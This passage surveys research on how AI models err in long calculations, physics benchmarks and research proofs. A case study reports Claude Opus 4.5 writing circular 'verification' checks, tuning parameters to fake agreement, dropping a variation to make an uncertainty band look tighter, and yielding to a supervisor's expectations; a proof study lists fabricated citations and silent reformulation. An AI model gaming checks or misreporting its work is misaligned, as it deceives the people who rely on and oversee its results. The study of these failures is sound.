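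This calculation assumes that checking never turns a correct step into a wrong one, and that the model is equally likely to catch any error. The second assumption is doubtful. A solver who thinks the constant-temperature formula applies to an insulated cylinder can check the arithmetic several times without finding the error, because they still believe the formula applies.

### A task with the facts and the plan supplied

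In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking", because they eventually fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models in those experiments had followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed. They suspected that the fault was in execution, which means carrying out steps already chosen. To measure how step accuracy changes over a long task, they designed one that tests little besides execution.

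The prompt contains a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters give the model one or more of these words, and it has to reply with the running total of all the numbers so far. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39. The model is given both the knowledge, in the list, and the plan, in the words for each turn, so it only has to look up each number and add it.

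The researchers first gave seven models one word per turn and had them answer without writing any steps. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake then fell quickly. Even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, it fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. Reaching that point in 15 turns implies an average accuracy of only about 95 percent.

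But the first turn is easier than the others, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to repeat the number it has looked up. Additional tests, in which the models did one part of the task at a time, give a fairer comparison. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When the experimenters gave them each number directly and asked for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the models also had to look up the numbers. The models had difficulty keeping an accurate total while doing something else, and testing only lookups or only addition would not have revealed this.

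Larger models lasted for considerably more turns than smaller ones in the same family. The task required no knowledge beyond the list, so the common explanation that larger models know more does not account for the difference. Larger models may last longer because they have several internal routes to the same result, so an error in one matters less. But voting among many answers from a smaller model, which should have a similar effect, did not produce gains as large.

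### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns did not cause the decline. If the previous total was 10 too high and the model added the next number correctly, the turn counted as correct.

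The experimenters considered two explanations. Models may work less well when there is more text to read, or they may make more mistakes after reading their own mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. Raising the share of wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further in every model, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models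 are better at picking up patterns in their context, which would explain why they were affected too.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why the horizon is short, because horizon length is the number of steps before the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to read. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes the run less likely to recover, whereas the optimistic calculation about repairs depends on runs recovering.

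There are some signs of self-conditioning outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as finding a product in an online shop. They judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

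### What thinking before each answer changes

The Qwen3 models can also run as reasoning models, and in that mode self-conditioning disappeared. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. The model may also attend less to its earlier answers. The researchers removed each chain of thought from the record before the next turn, and when they read the chains, they found no references to earlier answers.

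Two further results favour the second reason, at least in part. Models without a chain of thought also did better when the experimenters deleted all but the most recent turns, which left fewer old mistakes visible. Prompting models that were not trained as reasoning models to write a chain of thought did not solve the problem when the record still contained the earlier chains.

It is unclear how much of this protection carries over to derivations. Each step of the adding task needs only the last total and the next word, but step 30 of a derivation may depend on an assumption in step 2, so the early steps can't safely be deleted. A reasoning model that works through a derivation in a single chain of thought also has all its earlier lines in its context, including the wrong ones, and the experiment did not test for self-conditioning within one chain.

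Asking the models to check themselves gave mixed results. In one test, the prompt told them to verify their previous total every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks added so much text that the models ran out of space sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check, which can happen at any step when a check repeats the whole calculation.

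The final experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in one answer, using a chain of thought, while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. The right-hand column of the table applies the p^n formula to these results, so it is accurate only if the errors were independent and the models did not correct them.

| Model | Longest sum in one answer | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
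|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 numbers | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 numbers | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 numbers | 19 |

All four of these 2025 models would have scored at least 99.8 percent on a test of single additions, and it would have been hard to tell them apart. On a long sum, the best got 18 times as far as the worst. A model that can run a program doesn't need to add thousands of numbers itself, but many steps in a derivation, such as deciding whether a theorem applies, are hard to hand over to a program.

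### One wrong sign and one missing bar

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it.

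Three manuscripts failed, but only one step was wrong. Under the p^n model, these would be separate failures, but the second and third manuscripts could not have been right once the first was wrong. When papers build on each other, the relevant length is that of the whole chain of results, and a reader of the last paper may see only a small part of it.

Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses, so most of the problems were probably gaps that the model or its users could fix without abandoning the paper. The damage an error does depends less on how large it looks than on what later steps depend on it. A wrong sign might change nothing in an estimate with plenty of room to spare. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to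 three manuscripts, and expected people to find more. A count made after one day is a poor guide to the error rate of 722 manuscripts.

The other episode began with what looked like a similar mistake in *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results that OpenAI announced on August 1. One chapter concerns parallel repetition, in which players play n copies of a game at once and try to win them all. If the copies were independent, players with probability p of winning one copy would win all n with probability p^n, as in the model of errors above. The problem is harder because the players can coordinate their answers across the copies. An early audit reported that a lemma in this chapter reversed a condition.

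*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that the mistake was in the audit. The lemma assumes that the players have won a certain set of the games, and it requires their average chance of losing one of the remaining games to be above some threshold. The manuscript writes W for winning a game and W with a bar over it for losing. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and one could even construct a counterexample to it, but the manuscript did not contain that formula. A revised audit withdrew the claim.

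The auditors had made the same kind of error as a solver who copies 189 K as 198 K and then calculates correctly. Their reasoning was sound, so rechecking it would not have helped. They had to go back to the typeset page to find the problem.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the collection's ten chapters and found no confirmed substantive error in the main results. The assessments vary in depth, and one reviewer asked for a major revision of a chapter because parts of its analysis were too compressed to verify. OpenAI's model also wrote formal proofs of the results, which a program can check step by step.

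Some of the results no longer depend on a single chain of steps. One chapter of the collection disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when an algebra built from a group determines that group. Zhou, a mathematician working independently of OpenAI but with help from one of its models, found another counterexample, a single pair of groups, at about the same time. OpenAI's theorem is stronger because it gives an infinite family of counterexamples, but if its proof had a fatal error, Zhou's pair would still show that the conjecture is false.

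## Correct laws used wrongly in physics and mathematics

Choosing the wrong law can make a derivation fail even when the algebra is careful, as using the constant-temperature formula did for the insulated cylinder. To learn how often models make such mistakes, researchers collect wrong answers and look for the faulty step, but they first have to establish that the answers are wrong. In September 2026, a team led from Yale University reported that physics tests reject most answers from a leading model for reasons other than the answers being wrong.

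### Sorting the rejected answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports an audit of six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist of exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar matter, and CritPt, which covers research topics across physics. Every question is supposed to have one definite answer.

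The auditors, who were physicists, gave each case one of three labels. In a model error, the question is well posed and its reference answer is right, but the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the question is well posed and both answers are right, but the grading program marks the model's answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is defective, for instance because the question omits a necessary assumption that a solver could not infer.

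One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave no credit. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and lists three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Its reference answer was −√2, although neither quantity can be negative. The question's author had made an error in the final arithmetic, and GPT-5.6-Sol's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

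For four of the benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question from HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one at each sampled question from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. The original graders rejected every attempt at 250 of the 502 questions. The auditors attributed 143 of these failures to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to model errors.

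The labels involve judgment. Two reviewers examined 196 of the cases and disagreed about 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 22 of those 56, one of the two had chosen "model error". Counting all 22 as model errors would bring the total to at most 34, or 14 percent of the 250. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have influenced them. The 12 cases leave out any mistakes the model made on defective questions, because a defective question always counted as a benchmark error.

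### What the corrected scores measure

The auditors then retested the models, leaving out the questions they had found defective or, on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, repairing them where they could. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores as mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, except for the first CritPt score, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported as an average over five attempts.

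| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| PHYBench | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, then 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, then 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The scores before and after come from different sets of questions, and on HLE-Physics this could account for the whole rise. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions equals about 95.5 right answers. If none of these were on the 86 questions that the auditors excluded, the same answers would give a score of 82 percent on the remaining 116. The corrected score is therefore only as reliable as the decision to exclude those 86 questions. The method also favours GPT-5.6-Sol somewhat, since the auditors looked for defects only in questions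 that it had failed, and so did not review 104 of the 116 that remain. However, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose answers played no part in the selection, rose almost as much, from 47.0 to 75.7 percent.

Most of the rise on CritPt came from different grading. The official solutions are secret, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of the 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 percent against these solutions before any questions were changed. The auditors then repaired 19 questions and excluded two. Separately, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent on the corrected version.

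The auditors repaired questions by adding missing information. One CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The auditors tried not to make the physics easier, but this is hard to guarantee when choosing an assumption is part of solving the problem. They repaired 29 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions.

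GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 could also run programs and use other tools on the three expert-written benchmarks, so those scores do not measure how well the models derive results unaided. High scores on such questions have not yet led to similar success in research. The Yale team gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents similar to ones that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. The agents made much less progress than such agents had made in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. One possible reason is that the assumptions are given in a test question, whereas a physicist working on an open problem has to decide what to include and what to neglect.

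### Questions that the model kept getting wrong

On 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Some of these failures clearly show how a model can misuse a law it knows.

In one HLE-Physics question, a projectile explodes in flight. If gravity is the only outside force, the centre of mass of the fragments (their average position, weighted by mass) follows the path the intact projectile would have taken. All four attempts applied this law to the places where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, and once the first has landed, the ground also pushes on it, so the law no longer applies.

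Suppose the projectile is 20 metres up and moving horizontally at 10 metres per second when it explodes into two equal pieces. Taking the acceleration due to gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the intact projectile would have landed two seconds later and 20 metres further on. If the explosion changes the pieces' velocities by 5 metres per second, one forwards and the other backwards, both still land after two seconds, at 30 and 10 metres, and the average is 20 metres. If it instead pushes one piece straight up and the other straight down at 15 metres per second relative to the original motion, the lower piece lands after one second, at 10 metres, and the upper piece after four seconds, at 40 metres, so the average is 25 metres. The law about the centre of mass is still true, but it applies to the positions of the pieces at the same moment, and these pieces land at different times.

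Another HLE-Physics question involved the spectral action, a formula used to derive physical laws from the geometry of a space. In three of the four attempts, the model took a minus sign from a published calculation of something similar. The sign is correct in that calculation but wrong for this question.

In a third case, the model did all the physics correctly but answered a different question. In quantum field theory, the theory of particles and their interactions, physicists organise calculations with diagrams and divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor to avoid counting the same thing several times. The model correctly found symmetry factors of 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, which is 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, and got about 0.09. Because physicists normally divide by these factors, the model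 may have followed the usual procedure instead of the instruction.

A question from CMT-Benchmark asked whether a certain system is superconducting, meaning it carries electric current without resistance. In all four attempts, the model accepted that it is. But the question allowed the hopping strength, which describes how readily electrons move between sites, to be zero. At zero, electrons can still form pairs, as they do in superconductors, but they cannot move between sites, so the system cannot superconduct.

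*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* presents these as common patterns but does not count them, so it is not known how many of the 45 failures came from misapplied laws. Studies that count errors by type have mostly used weaker models.

### Where olympiad derivations first go wrong

In *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) graded individual steps to find out where derivations fail. They collected 11,586 olympiad-level problems from the training materials of Chinese secondary-school contestants and tested 18 models, all since replaced by newer ones. The best, Grok-4.2, got 33.7 percent of the final answers right. Three of the tested models also served as judges, dividing each response into steps and giving each step full marks, half marks or none.

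Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average, and weaker open models made theirs at around step 1.4. These early errors do not prove that the models had trouble setting up the problems, because a model with a constant 40 percent chance of error at every step would also make its first error at about step 2.5 on average.

The content of the errors is better evidence. Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers. The model had misread the situation or its stated conditions in 31 percent, chosen the wrong law or used a law outside its conditions in 25 percent, and made geometric mistakes in 8 percent. By this count, roughly two thirds of the failures came from setting up the problem. The rest were algebra errors (18 percent), incomplete derivations (13 percent) and arithmetic errors (6 percent). The published shares add up to 101 percent.

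Claude Opus 4.6 misapplied a law of orbits when asked whether a country between 20 and 50 degrees north could keep an unpowered satellite within its own airspace. It answered that a suitable orbit exists. None does, because the plane of every orbit passes through the centre of the Earth, so a satellite that goes north of the equator must also go south of it.

Misreading a problem and misapplying a law can be hard to tell apart. In another problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to prove that the peak of a black body's radiation spectrum rises with the fifth power of its temperature. (A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all light.) The model recalled the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which the total energy rises with the fourth power, and concluded that the peak must do the same, contradicting the statement it had been given. The total is the area under the spectrum, so it depends on the curve's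 width as well as its height. Doubling the temperature makes the peak 32 times as high but the curve half as wide, so the total increases by a factor of 16. Xu and colleagues classify this error as misreading the situation, though it could equally well count as applying a true law to the wrong quantity. They have no category for laws the model does not know, so their sample cannot show how often knowledge was missing.

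Grok-4.2 got 33.7 percent of the answers right but earned full marks for every step on only 21.8 percent of problems. At least a third of its right answers included a step that the judges marked down. Some of those steps may have reached the right result by luck or unsound reasoning, but the judges could also be too strict. For example, GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave half marks for a correct entropy formula in another model's response about two balls exchanging heat, because the response had not described the reversible process behind the formula. A human expert gave full marks, since the change in entropy depends only on the initial and final states. Across 800 responses, the judges' average score differed from the human score by 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the subject, with the largest differences in optics.

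If most failures come from setting up the problem, a program that does algebra should help only with the rest. When Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python on 400 of the problems, its score rose by 15 percentage points, which is consistent with the classification. The model failed about 72 percent of all the problems, and about a quarter of its sampled errors were in algebra or arithmetic, so removing those errors would add around 17 points. The comparison is approximate because the 400 problems had a larger share of numerical answers than the full set.

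### Misremembered theorems and misapplied ones

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, counted errors caused by missing knowledge. They read the working for 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, had failed in MATH, a benchmark that runs from secondary school to early university. They sorted the errors into 21 classes in five groups, with some problems belonging to more than one class.

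| Group | Errors | Largest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 230 | 77 inappropriate uses of a theorem, 57 conclusions that do not follow |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | 69 misread figures or tables, 53 ignored conditions, 31 added conditions |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | 61 wrong calculations, 39 wrong algebraic operations |
| Mathematical knowledge | 32 | 19 misremembered theorems or formulas, 13 confused concepts |
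| Other | 52 | 37 mistakes in copying out the final answer, 15 cases that were not model errors |

Errors of logic outnumbered errors of knowledge by 230 to 32, and inappropriate uses of a theorem outnumbered misremembered theorems or formulas by 77 to 19. Errors of use were therefore between four and seven times as common. Comparing the 19 with the 230 would be less fair, because it would set one class of error against a whole group. In most of the 77 inappropriate uses, as Yoshida and colleagues define the class, the model either used a theorem without meeting its conditions or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

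The classification relies on the written working, which does not always show what the model knew. If a model uses a theorem outside its conditions, it may have overlooked the conditions or never learned them. The result might also differ in subjects where the necessary facts are rarer than those of school mathematics.

Many of the other errors also involved conditions. In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether the friend packs them in boxes of 12 or of 13. The number of eggs must be one more than a multiple of 156, so the smallest possibilities are 1, 157 and 313. The model answered 157, which leaves the right remainder but ignores the minimum of 200.

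Yoshida and colleagues then added five questions to the prompt, such as whether the model had extracted all the conditions and checked the prerequisites of its theorems. With this prompt, Llama solved the egg problem, but over a separate set of 4,300 problems its wrong answers fell by only 3 percent, from 1,111 to 1,079. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers fell by 36 percent, from 692 to 443, but two simple questions about logic and understanding had already reduced them to 474. Most of Qwen's improvement therefore did not depend on the detailed list of errors.

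### How flawed questions affect these counts

Given the Yale audit, bad questions and bad grading may distort these counts too. The effect should be smaller for weaker models, because more of their rejected answers are real errors. If 5 questions in 100 are defective and a test rejects every answer to them, a weak model that also fails 38 of the 95 sound questions has 43 rejected answers, and the defects account for 12 percent of them. A strong model that fails only 2 of the sound questions has 7 rejected answers, and the defects account for 71 percent of them.

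This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. After removing answers equivalent to the reference, Yoshida and colleagues found only 15 of 583 failures in which the reference answer was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable. Their classification is therefore fairly safe from this problem. Their test of the new prompt is less so, because they counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and by that rule 1 − √2 does not match −√2 + 1. Llama failed about 26 percent of the problems in the prompt test, whereas the 583 classified failures were about 12 percent of the original set. The two tests used different settings, but some of the extra failures were probably correct answers in another form.

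PhysElite is more at risk of including questions that leave out information the solver needs. Xu and colleagues checked 800 of its problems and found no errors of transcription or translation and no faulty solution steps. However, the check was mainly for faithful copying and complete solutions, so it could have missed such questions. One of their sample problems tells the solver to make a spectrometer from a CD-ROM, measure a light sensor's response and work out the temperature of a lamp filament. The expected answer, about 2,940 K, depends on laboratory measurements that the text does not supply.

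Prize-winning students also struggled with the problems, scoring 48.5 percent even though Xu and colleagues kept the best of two or three students' scores for each problem. The problems may just be difficult, but defective questions would also lower the students' scores. All six error categories describe mistakes by the model, so any flawed question or wrongly rejected answer in the sample of 100 failures would have been counted as a model error. This makes the 25 percent for misapplied laws less certain, though examples such as the satellite are plainly errors by the model.

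### Experiments on older models

Missing knowledge seems to have been a larger part of the problem in earlier models. *Physics Reasoner* (Pang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors that GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, made on university physics problems. Misunderstood problems, missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge were about equally common. In one example, the model correctly included Coulomb's constant in the formula for the electric force between two charges but divided by it instead of multiplying.

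In another of their examples, GPT-3.5 clearly used a formula where it doesn't apply. The task was to find the electric field 12 centimetres from the centre of two charged spherical shells, one inside the other, with radii of 10 and 15 centimetres. Outside a uniformly charged shell, the field is the same as if all the charge were at the centre, but inside the shell its own charge produces no field. Only the inner shell therefore contributes at 12 centimetres, but GPT-3.5 used the outside formula for the outer shell as well. In the version where the outer shell carries half as much charge as the inner one, this mistake makes the calculated field 50 percent too strong.

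Pang and colleagues gave the model checklists for reviewing its work and a list of 122 formulas with descriptions that included conditions such as "outside the shell". Accuracy improved by an average of 5.8 percent over earlier methods. Because the model received the list and the checklists together, the overall gain does not show whether the model had lacked the formulas or failed to check their conditions.

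In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-4 a set of starting equations from physics and a goal equation, and asked for the steps between them. They then removed one or two of the starting equations, so that the model had to recall them or find another route. They rated 83 percent of the derivations correct with all the equations, 73 percent with one missing and 57 percent with two missing. The model could have failed either because it did not recall a missing equation or because it recalled the equation but used it badly.

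These ratings were lenient about physics because they mainly assessed the mathematics. Some derivations were coherent as algebra but made no physical sense. In quantum mechanics, measurable quantities such as position and momentum correspond to operations whose order matters, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle depends on this. One of GPT-4's derivations contained two equations that could both hold only if the order made no difference. Another, of Snell's law for the bending of light, set the speed of light to 1 metre per second on both sides of the boundary. Light bends at a boundary because its speed changes, so nothing in that derivation would cause the bending. A third derivation reached Gauss's law, which relates electric fields to charges, by a route that works only if the field and the charge density are the same everywhere, although the law itself has no such restriction.

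Meadows and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often worked backwards from the goal equation. In one case it produced the required last line by defining a quantity as the number 1, when that quantity should have been a vector.

Meadows, Valentino and Freitas, in *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, ran a similar test on derivations generated by a computer algebra program. When they removed the results of intermediate calculus steps from the prompt, GPT-4's reasoning errors rose by 1,000 percent. They also found that a common grading method, which scores how closely a derivation's text resembles a reference solution, was misleading. It ranked small models they had trained on such derivations above GPT-4, but their human assessment did not support that ranking. Wrong derivations could score well under this method if they resembled the reference,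 whereas the graders in the Yale audit rejected correct answers because they looked different from it.

### Changing the problem to remove a contradiction

A wrong setup sometimes leads to an impossible result, which can alert the solver to the mistake. But a model can instead remove the contradiction by changing the problem. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "modeling drift" for cases where the situation a model reasons about departs from the one in the question. The model may change a given quantity, invent a law or add an assumption without stating it.

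In the main example, a spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then descends along a quarter of a circle of radius R, into a region with an electric field. A and B are at the same height because the rail is horizontal, but the model writes that B is higher than A by R. This makes its energy equation wrong, and it finds that the square of the ball's speed is −gR, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is impossible because the square of a real speed can't be negative. The model then sets the electric field to zero instead of rechecking the heights, which removes the contradiction but means that the rest of the solution describes a different situation.

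Xu and colleagues give a similar example. Light knocks electrons out of a material, and the problem asks for the work function, the energy needed to free an electron. The fastest electrons move in a circle of radius 18 centimetres, but Claude Opus 4.6 used 18 metres. This makes their energy 10,000 times too large, far more than the light could have supplied. Subtracting it from the light's energy would give a negative work function, which is impossible. The model nevertheless answered 1.3 electronvolts, a plausible value that does not follow from its own numbers. The correct answer is 2.90 electronvolts.

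Yang and colleagues tried to reduce drift by training three small open models with two rewards in addition to the usual one for a correct answer. For the first, the model had to list the objects, conditions and governing equations before solving the problem, and a program compared the list with a reference. For the second, software turned the solution into a program and tested it, for example by checking that energy was conserved and that the output changed sensibly when the inputs did.

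The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 30.0 percent on the PhysReason set of physics problems before training. It scored 32.8 percent after training with only a reward for correct answers, and 47.9 percent when two new rewards were added. The improvement over other training methods was largest on easy and medium problems, which suggests that these models could do the calculations but were often working on the wrong problem. But adding either one of the new rewards to the answer reward raised the score to about 45 percent, so the gain did not come only from describing the situation correctly. Part of it also came from preliminary training on solutions in the new format. Without this, the model trained with all three rewards scored 37.3 percent.

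Yang and colleagues cite CMT-Benchmark as evidence that stronger models have the same problem. Its creators reported that models added assumptions the questions had not stated. The Yale auditors later found defects in 30 of its 50 questions, including missing assumptions. One question about interacting quantum spins did not say that the spins formed a single line, although one answer option was correct only if they did. A solver had to assume a line to reach the reference answer, so some of the assumptions that models added may have been necessary.

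The audit did find unjustified assumptions in answers to well-posed questions. In a CritPt question about how particles respond to light, certain parameters are complex numbers, and their phases can change the sign of the predicted interaction. GPT-5.6-Sol left out the phases in all four attempts. In one of them, it wrote that it was taking the parameters to be real, so a reader could check that assumption against the question.

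## Justifications that do not support the result

When a model states an assumption openly, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in one of its CritPt answers, a reader can object to it. Other derivations are harder to check because the stated reason does not support the result or had little to do with how the model reached it.

The helium in the insulated cylinder cools to 189 K. A solver who inverts the volume ratio has made an ordinary mistake, and a reader who repeats the step will find it. If the solver just writes "by a standard result, the gas cools to 189 K", confident wording covers a gap in the derivation, and the reader has nothing to check. Suppose instead that the person asking says they got 200 K, and the solver replies that helium's heat-capacity ratio is about 1.585, which gives 200 K. The algebra is right, but the true ratio is 1.667. The solver could have found 1.585 by working backwards from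 200 K. If so, this is an invented justification, meaning text presented as the reason for a result that the solver did not derive that way.

A reader cannot tell from the written answer alone which fault occurred, because the solver might have misremembered the ratio. To find out, one would have to look inside the solver or ask again without mentioning 200 K. Researchers can do both with a language model.

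### A physics paper in two weeks

In March 2026, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. He worked with it for the last two weeks of December 2025, giving it only written instructions and never editing its files. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself.

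When electrons collide with positrons at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. The distribution of the C-parameter has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations break down. Claude's task was to correct the prediction there. The calculation relies on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into factors for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy "soft" radiation.

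By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The draft looked professional, but its factorization formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results depended on this formula. Schwartz did not notice the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm it. This seems to have been an ordinary mistake, much like GPT-5.6-Sol's when it took a minus sign from a similar published calculation.

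The draft also stated in two places, without a derivation, that soft radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz told Claude to start from scratch, Claude found that the change depends on the square of the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the event. If that momentum becomes ten times smaller, a linear effect also becomes ten times smaller, but a quadratic effect becomes a hundred times smaller, so the unsupported statement would have given the wrong size for the soft contribution.

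Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with simpler calculations in the cases where they should. Claude wrote several "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, it described the coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition. This check is circular, because coefficients chosen to meet a condition will meet it whether or not the theory is right. Claude's code had a similar fault. The full prediction was supposed to reduce to a simpler one when a certain correction factor equalled 1, but Claude had programmed it as the simpler prediction multiplied by that factor, so it was bound to pass this test.

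The plots were unreliable too. Claude had adjusted parameters until theory and simulation agreed, instead of finding the errors that made them disagree. For a later plot, Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction moves when physicists vary choices that the theory leaves open. Claude left out one standard kind of variation because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother, so the result looked more certain than the calculation justified.

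Schwartz calls this faking and cheating. When he challenged Claude, it agreed, writing at one point that it had been "just masking the problem". Such admissions are weak evidence of what happened, because Claude wrote them afterwards to a supervisor who had made his suspicions clear, and Schwartz found that under pressure it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want. The altered parameters and the missing variation are better evidence because they do not depend on Claude's account of itself.

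The project still succeeded. After Schwartz told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive that part from first principles, Claude corrected the factorization formula and recalculated the results that depended on it. Claude also ran the field's standard cross-checks in about five minutes each, though Schwartz had to name them first. The paper appeared on January 5, 2026, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

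The final plot, which Schwartz confirmed after many cross-checks, looks similar to the one Claude had faked, so nobody could have told from the curves alone which one to trust. A single project cannot show how often this happens, and newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5, but the case is unusually informative because an expert traced the errors to their sources.

### Four ways for a research proof to fail

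Gaps are easier to locate in proofs, since every step should be written down. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, which poses ten questions from their own mathematical research, and kept the answers secret. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematician who contributed each question commented on the models' best attempts.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures described in these comments into four types.

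| Type | What goes wrong | Example from First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The proof relies on a paper, lemma or attribution that the model invented | Lemmas that do not exist in a well-known topology paper |
| Smuggled premise | The proof asserts an important claim without proof or citation | A false claim that two probability measures are equivalent |
| Silent reformulation | The proof solves an easier problem than the one set | A random process built from the formula that the question ruled out |
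| Local-to-global gap | Each local step works, but nothing shows that the pieces fit together | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no valid way to join the parts |

The random process came from a question by Lauren Williams, who asked for a process that settles into a particular distribution and required that its rules not use the polynomials that define the distribution. The models used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general recipe that turns the formula for any distribution into a process that settles into it. The construction works, but it makes the question trivial. Some attempts replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula, which followed the wording of the requirement but avoided the difficulty in the same way.

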